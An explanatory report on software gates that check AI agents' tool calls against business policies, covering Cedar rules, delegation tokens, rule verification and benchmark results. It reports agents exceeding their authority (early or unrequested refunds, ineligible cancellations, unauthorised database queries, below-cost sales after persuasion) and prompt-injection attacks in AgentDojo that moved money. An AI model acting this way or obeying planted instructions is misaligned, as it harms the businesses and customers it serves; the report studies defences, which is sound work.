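InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS with three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 and a cap of $5,000. Dogwood records one event when a call is requested and another when the tool responds. A rule that adds up responses allows all three transfers because no responses have been recorded yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, which blocks the third transfer.

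Counting requests isn't always right, however. A rule that allows only one transfer a minute has to check for responses, because a check for requests would find the request being decided and block every transfer. Counting requests can also wrongly block transfers, because a transfer that fails after the gate has allowed it still counts toward the total.

Reserving the budget before acting prevents two requests from spending the same money. A ledger checks whether enough money is left and sets the amount aside in one indivisible step. It makes the deduction permanent if the payment succeeds and returns the money if it fails. If $100 is left and two $80 refunds are requested, the first reserves $80 and leaves $20, so the second cannot proceed. If the ledger read the balance in one step and changed it in another, both requests could read the same $100.

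AgentCore's session rules could not enforce this daily budget, even if the rule used the right word. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a total covers only one session, and the two customers would normally be in different sessions. The caller also supplies the session identifier, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS says that a limit on the number of calls in a session is not a security control against a determined caller.

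The period can be at most 24 hours, so session rules can't enforce a monthly allowance like the one at the vehicle dealership in Gangadhar's study. Adding or changing a session rule also ends the open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history. A company-wide budget should therefore be kept in a shared ledger, and the refund system should reserve the amount before it pays. Session rules are better suited to problems within one conversation, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

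### Delegation chains

The examples so far give the assistant a limit of its own, but an assistant often works for a particular person on a particular task. It may then pass part of the work to another agent. This sequence is a delegation chain. If everyone in it is entitled to delegate, the effective limit is the lowest one:

effective limit = min(person's limit, agent's limit, task's limit).

Suppose a sales manager who may give up to 20% off asks the assistant to prepare a quote with no more than 5% off. The assistant's own limit is 10%, so the effective limit is 5%. If a junior salesperson with an 8% limit asked for a quote without setting a limit for the task, the effective limit would be 8%.

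In Cedar, one matching permit rule is enough to allow a call, so if a manager's 20% rule and the assistant's 10% rule both match, the higher limit applies. A single matching forbid rule is enough to refuse the call, even if a permit rule also matches. The company can therefore make the lowest limit apply by writing each limit as a forbid rule against larger discounts. It could also put all the limits into the condition of a single permit rule.

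The gate also needs the identity of the user the agent is working for. Teleport, which sells identity software, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each ask an agent to update an order. An interceptor adds the user's identity to each request. Bob's role has permission to use the update tool but Alice's doesn't, so the gate refuses her agent.

Signed credentials can carry such information from one system to the next. OAuth token exchange lets software swap a user's token for one that identifies both the user and the agent acting for them, and that can have narrower permissions. Rich authorization requests, another OAuth extension, can specify a payment's amount and recipient, whereas an ordinary token might only grant access to "payments". A signed payment mandate records the purchase a customer has allowed an agent to make, for example a product and a maximum price, so a merchant or payment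 company can check it.

A credential can include a limit, but the system that receives the credential has to enforce that limit. A valid credential also doesn't prove that the delegation was allowed. At the Canadian defence department described earlier, the holder of a position may not pass financial authority to a subordinate. If the same rule applied to software, an agent working for that person would have no authority to spend, whatever its token contained.

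Suresh and Gao's system shows how software can stop authority from growing along the chain. A token states the permitted action *a*, the resource *r*, the number of calls *b* and the expiry time *e*. A token that an agent can pass on also states how many further times agents may delegate it, *d*. When a supervising agent creates a token for a worker, marked here with a prime, the system requires

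*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

The worker can therefore do the same thing to the same resource, no more often and for no longer. Because *d* falls at every step, the chain must end. Before each call, a gateway traces the worker's token back to the original and checks at every link that the signature is valid, the limits have not grown and nobody has revoked the token. In a sample policy for a bank, a token to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds. This leaves little time for a credential to keep working after the authority behind it has ended, which is the problem Blackburn and colleagues raised.

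The number *b* counts calls, so a limit in dollars needs a separate rule. The conditions also compare each worker only with its supervisor. A supervisor with three calls could give three to each of two workers and satisfy every inequality, even though the workers could then make six calls in total. A shared limit therefore needs a shared counter here too.

### Finding mistakes before the rules go live

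Rules that each look sensible can still conflict or leave something out. The policy language Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so its rules can be translated into logical formulas. A program called a solver can then search all possible requests at once for these problems, while ordinary tests try only a few.

For the quoting rules, someone could use the solver to look for a quote below $14,000 that the gate would allow. With only the assistant's permit in place, such a quote exists. For example, a price of $13,500 on an item listed at $15,000 is exactly 10% off. Once the company adds the forbid rule, no such quote exists. In *ActGov*, Zhang and colleagues use this method to look for cases that the rules allow but a stated safety requirement prohibits. Each case shows what to fix, and they put the rules into use only when the solver finds no more.

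AWS's analysis tool checks for several kinds of mistake. In AWS's article on choosing Cedar, one refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. No customer can meet that condition, so the rule permits nothing; its author meant "or". Another rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it permits the discount at any quantity. The article also has a rule that permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, which cancels the first rule completely.

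The tool can also compare two versions of the rules. In AWS's example, an exception blocks discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that it applies only to orders larger than 200 units. This narrows the exception, so the new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition units that the old version blocked, even though the added condition looks stricter. The tool reports the new version as "more permissive".

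A company can choose whether such findings block a new rule. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, a strict setting checks the new rule together with all existing ones and rejects it if there is any finding. A looser setting checks only that the rule fits the available tools and inputs.

Overly strict rules are also worth looking for, because they block legitimate actions. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool takes a list of legitimate tasks and checks whether an agent could obtain all the permissions each task needs. In their banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain because its conditions were inconsistent.

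This kind of analysis has limits. *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (AWS, 2023) reports mathematical proofs about how Cedar's engine evaluates rules, but these proofs cannot show that a company wrote the right rules. Oracle, which describes a similar design, notes that the result also depends on how completely the rules cover the policy and how accurate the supplied facts are. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's session conditions do not support Cedar's automated analysis. Cumulative limits, where one word can let simultaneous payments through, therefore need particularly careful testing.

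The solver would also miss the error in the $500 refund rule, because the rule permits some refunds, refuses others, and contradicts no other rule. The error shows up only when someone compares the rule with the original sentence or tries a refund of exactly $500. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records the result of applying a rule without enforcing it. A company could run the rule in that mode on real requests for a few weeks and review the logged refusals before enforcing it.

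## How often do AI agents break rules they have been given, and how much does a gate help?

Gates take work to write and test, so they are worth it only if agents would otherwise break the rules. Researchers have measured this mostly in simulated customer service, where they can run the same request many times with and without a gate.

### A simulated service desk

Much of the evidence comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test for customer-service agents. The agent works for an airline, a retailer or a phone company. It has a written policy, a customer database and a set of tools, while a second language model plays the customer from a script. There are 50 airline tasks and about 115 in each of the other two domains. In the phone company tasks, the simulated customer can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode when the agent asks.

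The tools enforce only part of the policy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the test, gives examples from the airline. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent can break that rule without receiving a warning.

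The conversation in each task can take any course. In the airline and retail tasks, software compares the final database with the one outcome that both the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It may also check that the agent gave the customer certain information. The telecom tasks check the final state in other ways, such as by testing whether the customer's phone now has a connection.

One run is a poor guide to reliability, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* repeated trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

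C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five trials. Its pass^1 is 80%. There are ways to choose ten different pairs from the five trials, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 60%. Its pass^5 is zero. A company that handles the same kind of refund every day needs a high pass^k, because an agent that usually follows the policy will still break it regularly.

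### Four gates at an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four hand-written gates to the airline tasks. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that can read the database and gives the agent a reason when it rejects a call. One gate blocks cancellations that are not allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or flight status. The others block wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read in that session.

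Reddy and colleagues first tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, running each of the 50 tasks five times. Without gates, it succeeded in 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so an operator reading the conversation might have noticed nothing. With gates, the success rate rose to 42.0%. When they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, it rose almost as much, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Reliability improved more, with pass^5, the chance that five runs of the same task all succeed, rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

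GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did much better without gates, at 61.2%, and reached 71.6% with them. The gates rejected a call in 43 of its 250 runs (17%), so this far stronger model still attempted calls that broke the rules. However, Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and their 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Some gates worked much better than others. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as false if the benchmark's reference solution included the blocked call. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of them falsely, and accounted for nearly all the gain. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them falsely. Across all four gates, 60 of 302 blocks were false, about one in five.

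### Why blocking a step can raise success

An agent can complete more tasks when software refuses some of its actions. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking that the policy says must stand. The task succeeds only if the booking is still in the database at the end. Without a gate, the agent cancels the booking and the task fails, even though the tool reports success. A gate blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, so the agent can explain the refusal or look for something the policy does permit.

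In one task, a customer lies to get a booking cancelled. Agents with the cancellation gate solved it in all 16 attempts, while each setup without the gate solved it at most once in 16. The gate checks the booking record, so the customer's story doesn't affect its decision.

If this explanation is right, the gain should come from tasks where a gate blocks something. Roughly,

overall gain = share of tasks with a block × gain on those tasks.

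For GPT-4o-mini, gates blocked calls on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. Because they make up 52% of all tasks, they account for 10.0 of the 12.4 points gained overall (0.52 × 19.2). The other 2.4 points came from tasks where no gate blocked anything, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

A gate therefore adds little where the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks, where the tools mostly enforce them, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A block also doesn't help if the agent can't find another way to complete the task. In one airline task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

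### More rules and newer models

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a more general gate, FORGE, with three newer models. Other papers sometimes cite an earlier version, which called the system PCAS and may give different figures from those below.

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. The system records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of them could have influenced others. A rule can therefore depend on what happened earlier, such as whether a customer asked for checked bags before the agent added them. Palumbo and colleagues wrote several dozen rules for each of the airline and retail domains. Every agent had the written policy in its prompt, with or without FORGE. The table gives success rates in percent, without FORGE and then with it, over four trials of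 each task.

| Agent | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^4 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 72.0 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 77.5 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 68.0 | 87.5 → 87.3 | 74.6 → 77.2 |

FORGE blocked at least one call in 11% of airline trials and 10% of retail trials. The blocked calls included attempts to cancel ineligible bookings, add bags nobody had requested, send refunds to the wrong place and change orders without the customer's confirmation. Of the trials with a block, 76% in airline and 82% in retail still succeeded.

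The gains again came mainly from tasks where the gate intervened. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked a given model at least once, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other airline tasks, it stayed at 84.8%.

The table's pass^4 figures are less certain. Gemini's pass^4 fell by 8.3 points on the 48 airline tasks where FORGE blocked none of its calls, and GPT-5.2's rose by 12.9 points on the equivalent tasks for that model. Chance probably explains much of both changes.

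The checks added little delay or expense. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. The average cost of a trial, including the extra conversation after the gate blocked an action, rose by about 3.5% in the airline trials and 2% in the retail trials.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested a rule closer to delegated authority. In a system of five agents that investigates drug side effects, an agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a US government database of drug labels. Agents given only prompt instructions made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 trials and broke the rule in every trial. FORGE stopped all such queries. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way, but with FORGE the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

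### Counting violations in smaller models

A blocked call shows what an agent tried to do, but not necessarily what would have happened without the gate. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LEANGUARD*. They ran five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, once on each task in all three τ²-bench domains. Their gate uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check, and they proved that the gate's decisions follow the stated meaning of the rules.

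A language model acting as judge flagged 9.7% of the runs without a gate as breaking the policy. Applying the Lean rules to the same 1,390 runs identified at least 33 forbidden calls that executed and changed data, in 28 runs (2%). The judge also considered policy rules that nobody had translated into Lean, so the 2% misses some violations. But in one set of guarded runs, the judge wrongly flagged 18 roaming activations, which were permitted because the customer's line was abroad. The true rate is therefore uncertain, even with complete records of what the agents did.

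Under the gate, none of the calls forbidden by the Lean rules executed. Over two sets of guarded runs, it stopped 1,702 calls, some for several reasons:

| Reason for stopping the call | Calls |
|---|---|
| No authority, such as a missing confirmation or someone else's record | 572 |
| Invalid call, such as a tool the agent doesn't have | 551 |
| Wrong order, such as acting before identifying the customer | 411 |
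| Prohibited by the policy in any case | 313 |

These numbers overstate the harm prevented. Most of the invalid calls came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone, which they couldn't have done anyway. Agents also repeated blocked calls, sometimes several times. Of the calls in the wrong order, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's policy, so some of those may have been false blocks.

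The gate did not raise task success here. Success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and suggested what to do. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% was not significant. The likely reason for the lack of improvement is that forbidden changes were rare in the runs without the gate, so it had few failures to prevent.

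These smaller models also rarely recovered from a refusal. When the refusal came without an explanation, they later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions. Explanations raised this to 9.1%. Some blocked actions were never permissible, so the best possible rate is below 100%, but a company using a small model should expect many refusals to end the attempt.

A gate that grants too little authority can block legitimate work. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it on DTap, a separate benchmark that includes injection attacks, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

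### Giving an agent the policy or enforcing it

An agent might break a rule because it never saw the rule, or because it saw the rule and didn't follow it. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested these two causes separately. They work for Skilder, which sells a system that gives an agent only the tools and instructions for its current role, and they tested a simulated version of that system.

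In the experiment, a business customer wants a refund after an outage. The policy requires the agent to check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit. The agent may refund up to $500 only after the customer has declined both offers. Six models each tried the task five times in every setup, and all could get the same policy from the same tool. In two setups, a gate blocked any refund until the agent had completed the earlier steps.

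| Setup | Refunded too early | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All tools visible, no gate | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Separate specialist agents, no gate | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Tools limited by role, no gate | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| All tools visible, with gate | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Tools limited by role, with gate | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Limiting tools by role seems to have helped agents follow the policy, but only the gate eliminated early refunds. The gate worked just as well without Skilder's role system, so this result doesn't especially favour the company's product. With 30 trials per setup, the difference between 24 and 27 correct results means little.

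Another test involved an authority threshold. A customer demanded a $1,200 refund, and the agent was supposed to escalate the request without paying anything. With all tools visible and no limit in the software, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. These agents had only general instructions and hints in the tool descriptions, so some of them paid because they didn't know the rule. With a $500 limit in Skilder's simulated gate, no agent paid more than $500.

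In nine of those 60 trials, however, an agent paid $500 even though the customer had not agreed to a partial refund. Each payment was within the limit, so the gate allowed it. To block such payments, the gate would need another rule, such as requiring a record that the customer had accepted the smaller sum.

### Discounts under persuasion

Experiments at a small shop in San Francisco offer some evidence from real customers. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage stock and set prices at a self-service shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that the agent was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

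The agent lost money over the month, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* attributes to low prices and discounts. Anthropic reports that its employees goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The employees were playing with it, and ordinary customers might push less hard or less inventively. Still, a general instruction to make a profit did not stop the agent from agreeing to unprofitable sales.

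For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and added a second agent as its "CEO", which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Because both the model and the supervision changed, the experiment can't show how much the supervisor contributed. The supervisor was also a language model, so it could be persuaded too. A price floor enforced by ordinary software would have blocked every sale below cost, whatever the customer argued.

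### Stronger models

Better models seem to break these rules less often. At the simulated airline, FORGE blocked GPT-5.2 on 19 of the 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on two. But a strong model can still make a poor decision within its limits. In one setup of the $1,200 refund test, Claude Opus 4.7 paid $500 that nobody had requested in four of ten trials.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which these experiments did not test.

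### How well the results transfer

A company can't use these experiments to estimate its own violation rate. The rate depends heavily on how often customers ask for something forbidden, and benchmark designers include such requests deliberately. When Reddy and colleagues selected eight tasks with many of the violations their gates were meant to stop, the gain rose from 12.4 points to 30. They also looked for a second benchmark with suitable tools and rules but found none, so much of the evidence comes from the same simulated airline and shop.

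The simulated customers also make errors. Barres and colleagues found a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in the original retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In their telecom tasks, the figures were 16% and 6%. Palumbo and colleagues had to change the simulated customer's instructions because the customer sometimes left before the agent had finished. Such errors can make a good agent fail, but they should affect runs with and without a gate about equally.

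The scores also miss some violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks, because the final database would be correct. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail trials run without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those 17 received full marks. Higher task success is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent followed the rules.

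The gates enforce only the rules written into them. The τ²-bench policy tells agents to make one tool call at a time, but FORGE's rules don't include this requirement. Agents made several calls at once in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, with or without FORGE running.

A related problem is that the gates and the scores come from the same policy. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates for the airline policy and tested them on airline tasks whose correct answers follow that policy. They held back no tasks for a final test and did not check whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have achieved the same gain. Sankar and colleagues report that no forbidden call executed, but they define "forbidden" by the gate's own rules. Their result shows that the gate intercepted those calls, but a gate with wrong rules, such as the faulty refund rule described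 earlier that refuses refunds of exactly $500, would also have a perfect record by that measure.

Some of the facts behind the decisions are also uncertain. FORGE's airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a change, but a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation counts, even if it concerned a different booking. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact action, but the language model they used to simulate the confirmation screen sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. A company could avoid this by having the customer press a button that names the booking and the amount.

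Sankar and colleagues used an automated tool to draft their rules from the policy text, then corrected them by hand. As with Cedar, the proofs would not reveal a requirement missing from the rules.

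## Can a language model turn a policy manual into working rules?

Writing and correcting rules by hand takes someone who understands both the policy and the software. The three τ²-bench policies are short, but Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of Lean, to cover the parts that software can enforce. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, count 43 separate requirements in the 167-line airline policy. A company's manuals can be far longer, and each revision may require more programming.

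The easy alternative is to put the manual in the agent's prompt. *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the documentation of a software library called ToolGuard, calls this a "best-effort" strategy, and agents at the simulated airline broke rules that were in their prompts. Researchers have therefore tried using a language model to translate the manual into checks on the agent's actions. In some designs, the model judges each tool call against the manual while the agent works. In others, it writes program code or chooses rules from a fixed vocabulary beforehand, and other software then checks the result.

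### A model that judges every change

PolicyGuard adds a second model, the verifier, between the agent and its tools. Before the agent changes any record, the verifier reads the policy, the conversation so far and a model-written checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. The verifier does not check lookups.

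This approach suits rules that depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. Kang and colleagues counted 29 of the 43 airline requirements as depending on an earlier lookup or on what someone said, such as whether the customer agreed after hearing the full booking details. They also tested a version of the verifier without the checklist. When that version couldn't see the conversation, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it should have changed a booking. When it could, the agent succeeded in 26% of such runs.

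With the full system, the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In retail and telecom, where Kang and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4, the gain was about one percentage point.

The verifier can also misjudge. In one run, it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not answered with the single word "yes". In another, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held enough money for a $192 charge, although its instructions said to trust only values from tool results. The booking tool then refused the payment because the balance was too low. Under normal conditions, GPT-5.4 with the verifier succeeded on all 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had already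 approved the request, it succeeded on only 21.

### Code that a model writes once

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ToolGuard, in which a model reads the policy documents and writes ordinary guard code for each tool before the agent starts work. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which presents a competing system, ToolGuard rewrites the code until it passes a set of tests. A model also writes the examples of compliance and violation that the tests are based on, so a misreading of the policy could end up in both the code and the tests.

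Langflow, a tool for building agents, includes ToolGuard and demonstrates it with an example clinic that gives discounts to Gold customers. The developer describes the policy in plain language, reviews the generated code and approves it before it runs. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* says later runs can reuse the stored code without the company paying for a new translation each time.

Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard with PolicyGuard on the airline tasks. ToolGuard raised GPT-5.4's success over four trials from 46% to 52%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44%. It blocked more than 70% of all attempted changes, including many legitimate ones. They attribute this to its guards being unable to read the conversation. However, *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes ToolGuard as able to use conversation history, so the problem may lie in the setup Kang's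 team tested.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. Their system first asks the user about anything unclear in the request. A model writes the policy code and a list of formal conditions, and the system runs automatically generated tests. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove a statement of the form

{*P*} code {*Q*},

which means that if *P* is true before the code runs, *Q* will be true afterwards. For the quoting assistant, *P* might say that both prices are positive numbers, and *Q* that whenever the code answers "allow", the price is at least 90% of the list price. If the proof fails, the verifier's error report goes back to the model, which tries again.

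A model also wrote *P* and *Q*, so the proof shows only that the code matches the model's reading of the policy, which may be wrong. At runtime, a model extracts the code's inputs from the agent's data. If it took the list price from an old brochure, the proven code would still compare the wrong numbers.

### Rules from a fixed vocabulary

Yu and colleagues give the model less freedom. Their system, NOMOS, translates a policy in four passes:

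1. **Parse.** Software splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A model proposes rules for each clause. It can use only conditions from a prepared list, such as "the user has not been authenticated". It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the results that a majority of the attempts support.
3. **Resolve.** Software checks whether each proposed rule could work, and repairs or rejects those that could not.
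4. **Materialize.** Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

NOMOS reduces the engineering work, but a person still has to prepare the conditions (34 for the three τ²-bench domains) and the code that evaluates them.

The retail policy shows why the third pass is necessary. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. Because the rule also blocked the two tools that authenticate customers, one by email and the other by name and zip code, no customer could have been authenticated.

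NOMOS finds the error with a table that lists which tools can satisfy each condition. The table lists the two authentication tools for this condition, so NOMOS removes them from the rule and leaves the rest intact. A second table lists the inputs each condition uses, so NOMOS can find rules that need information a tool call doesn't contain. These checks need no language model or solver.

| Fault in a proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
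|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that could satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an input the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total faulty | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

Most of the other proposals were duplicates from the five attempts. NOMOS ended up with ten rules for the airline and five for the shop.

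To measure what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues switched them off for another set of proposals. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. Using a larger commercial model for the extraction did not solve the problem. One of its airline rules would have blocked every call because it required authentication, which the airline has no tool for.

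NOMOS checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

### Replaying past conversations

A rule can run without errors and still forbid the wrong thing. The telecom policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate.

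Yu and colleagues found this by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate and counting how often each rule would have blocked a call in runs where the agent completed its task. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition governed the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls, so only the part about payment requests needed fixing.

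NOMOS flags a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of calls to a given tool. None of the airline or retail rules reached that level, but a rule can wrongly refuse some calls without reaching it. One airline rule, based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", also refused customers who wanted to keep their flights and move to a better cabin, which another clause permits. Replay also can't reveal a missing rule, because it tests only existing rules.

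### Fewer forbidden changes

Yu and colleagues then tested the rules with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, as the agent. To keep the evaluation independent, they measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules rather than the gate's own rules.

The results depend on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause, which requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes" before changing anything. If a customer says yes to a list of two changes, that yes could cover both, or the agent might have to ask again before the second. The table shows the share of executed changes that broke the policy under each reading.

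| Domain and reading | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one yes per change | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, one yes for the whole list | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail, one yes per change | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail, one yes for the whole list | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate helps under both readings, but nearly half of the airline agent's original violations no longer count if one yes can cover a list. With the gate, the airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Its task success rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although this figure comes from a single run and the rise could be chance. A hand-written set of 16 rules gave 42.8%, so the machine-translated rules were at least no worse here. In retail, success did not change significantly.

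Missing rules explain many of the remaining violations. Of the 40 in retail, 21 involved clauses about where refunds may go or about exchanging an item for itself, and NOMOS had produced no rule for either. The model had proposed rules for only eight of the retail policy's 12 sections and six of the airline policy's eight. Some of the other sections may contain nothing a gate could enforce, but when the model overlooks an enforceable clause, the checks can't catch the omission because there is no rule to test.

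### Payments under attack

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, while the material they read contains planted instructions to do something else. It has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for its banking tasks and revised it after the first version blocked legitimate work. NOMOS turned the policy into three rules: pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history, accept a new password only from the user, and make no change that the user did not ask for.

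They compared NOMOS with Progent, which also uses software to check the tool and its inputs on every call. In the version of Progent they tested, a language model writes new rules for each user request, whereas NOMOS translates the policy once.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
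| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With NOMOS running, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 runs, and the gate refused it every time. The attacks' zero success rate therefore isn't due to an unusually cautious agent.

Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill". Such a request doesn't name the recipient's account, so rules based on it can't restrict where the money goes. The NOMOS rule blocks payments to unknown accounts however the user phrases the request, but it also blocks the legitimate payment if the account number appears only in the bill.

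The comparison may be unfair to Progent, because the same small open model wrote its rules. Yu and colleagues note that Progent's developers reported a 1.0% attack success rate with model-written rules, and a drop of only three points in the share of tasks completed. The 8.3-point drop with NOMOS is also uncertain, since it comes from just 16 tasks, each run three times.

Some injected payments went through even though the benchmark's measure was zero. In eight of the 288 runs, the agent sent money because of a planted instruction, but the recipient was already in the account's history, so the policy allowed the payment. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250. That included four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. A limit on the amount could have stopped the large payments, but the policy had none.

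The loss of legitimate work was much greater in AgentDojo's office messaging tasks, where completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as a link in a colleague's message. A rule that accepts only links and recipients the user has named blocks these as well as an attacker's. The approach works better for payments, since users usually name the recipient or have paid them before.

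### Comparing the designs

| System | Does a model run at each check? | What the system checks in advance | Where a model's mistake can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | Yes, to decide | The checklist, using another model | The checklist and every decision |
| ToolGuard | No | The code, with tests | The code and the tests |
| VeriGuard | Yes, to supply facts | The code, with tests and a proof | The conditions to prove and the facts |
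| NOMOS | No | The rules, with structural checks and replay | The choice of rules |

PolicyGuard is cheap but slow. Based on Kang and colleagues' totals, it added about one cent to the cost of an airline task. It also added 13 to 45 seconds to the average task, depending on the model. A NOMOS decision takes a few millionths of a second and costs almost nothing.

PolicyGuard also depends most on model quality. Yu and colleagues built a similar verifier and found that its task success did not differ significantly from that of their own gate. When they replaced the verifier's model with a small local one, the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all five runs fell from 38% to 16%, compared with 32% for the gate. Kang and colleagues saw a smaller drop with a cheaper commercial model, from 58% to 52% over four runs.

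ToolGuard and NOMOS always give the same answer for the same facts, so a company can test a decision in advance and rely on getting the same result later. This makes them a better fit for refund and discount limits, while a verifier like PolicyGuard could handle rules that depend on what a customer meant. However, companies can't use NOMOS because Yu and colleagues' company, Corners, has not released it.

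### Writing Cedar rules in English

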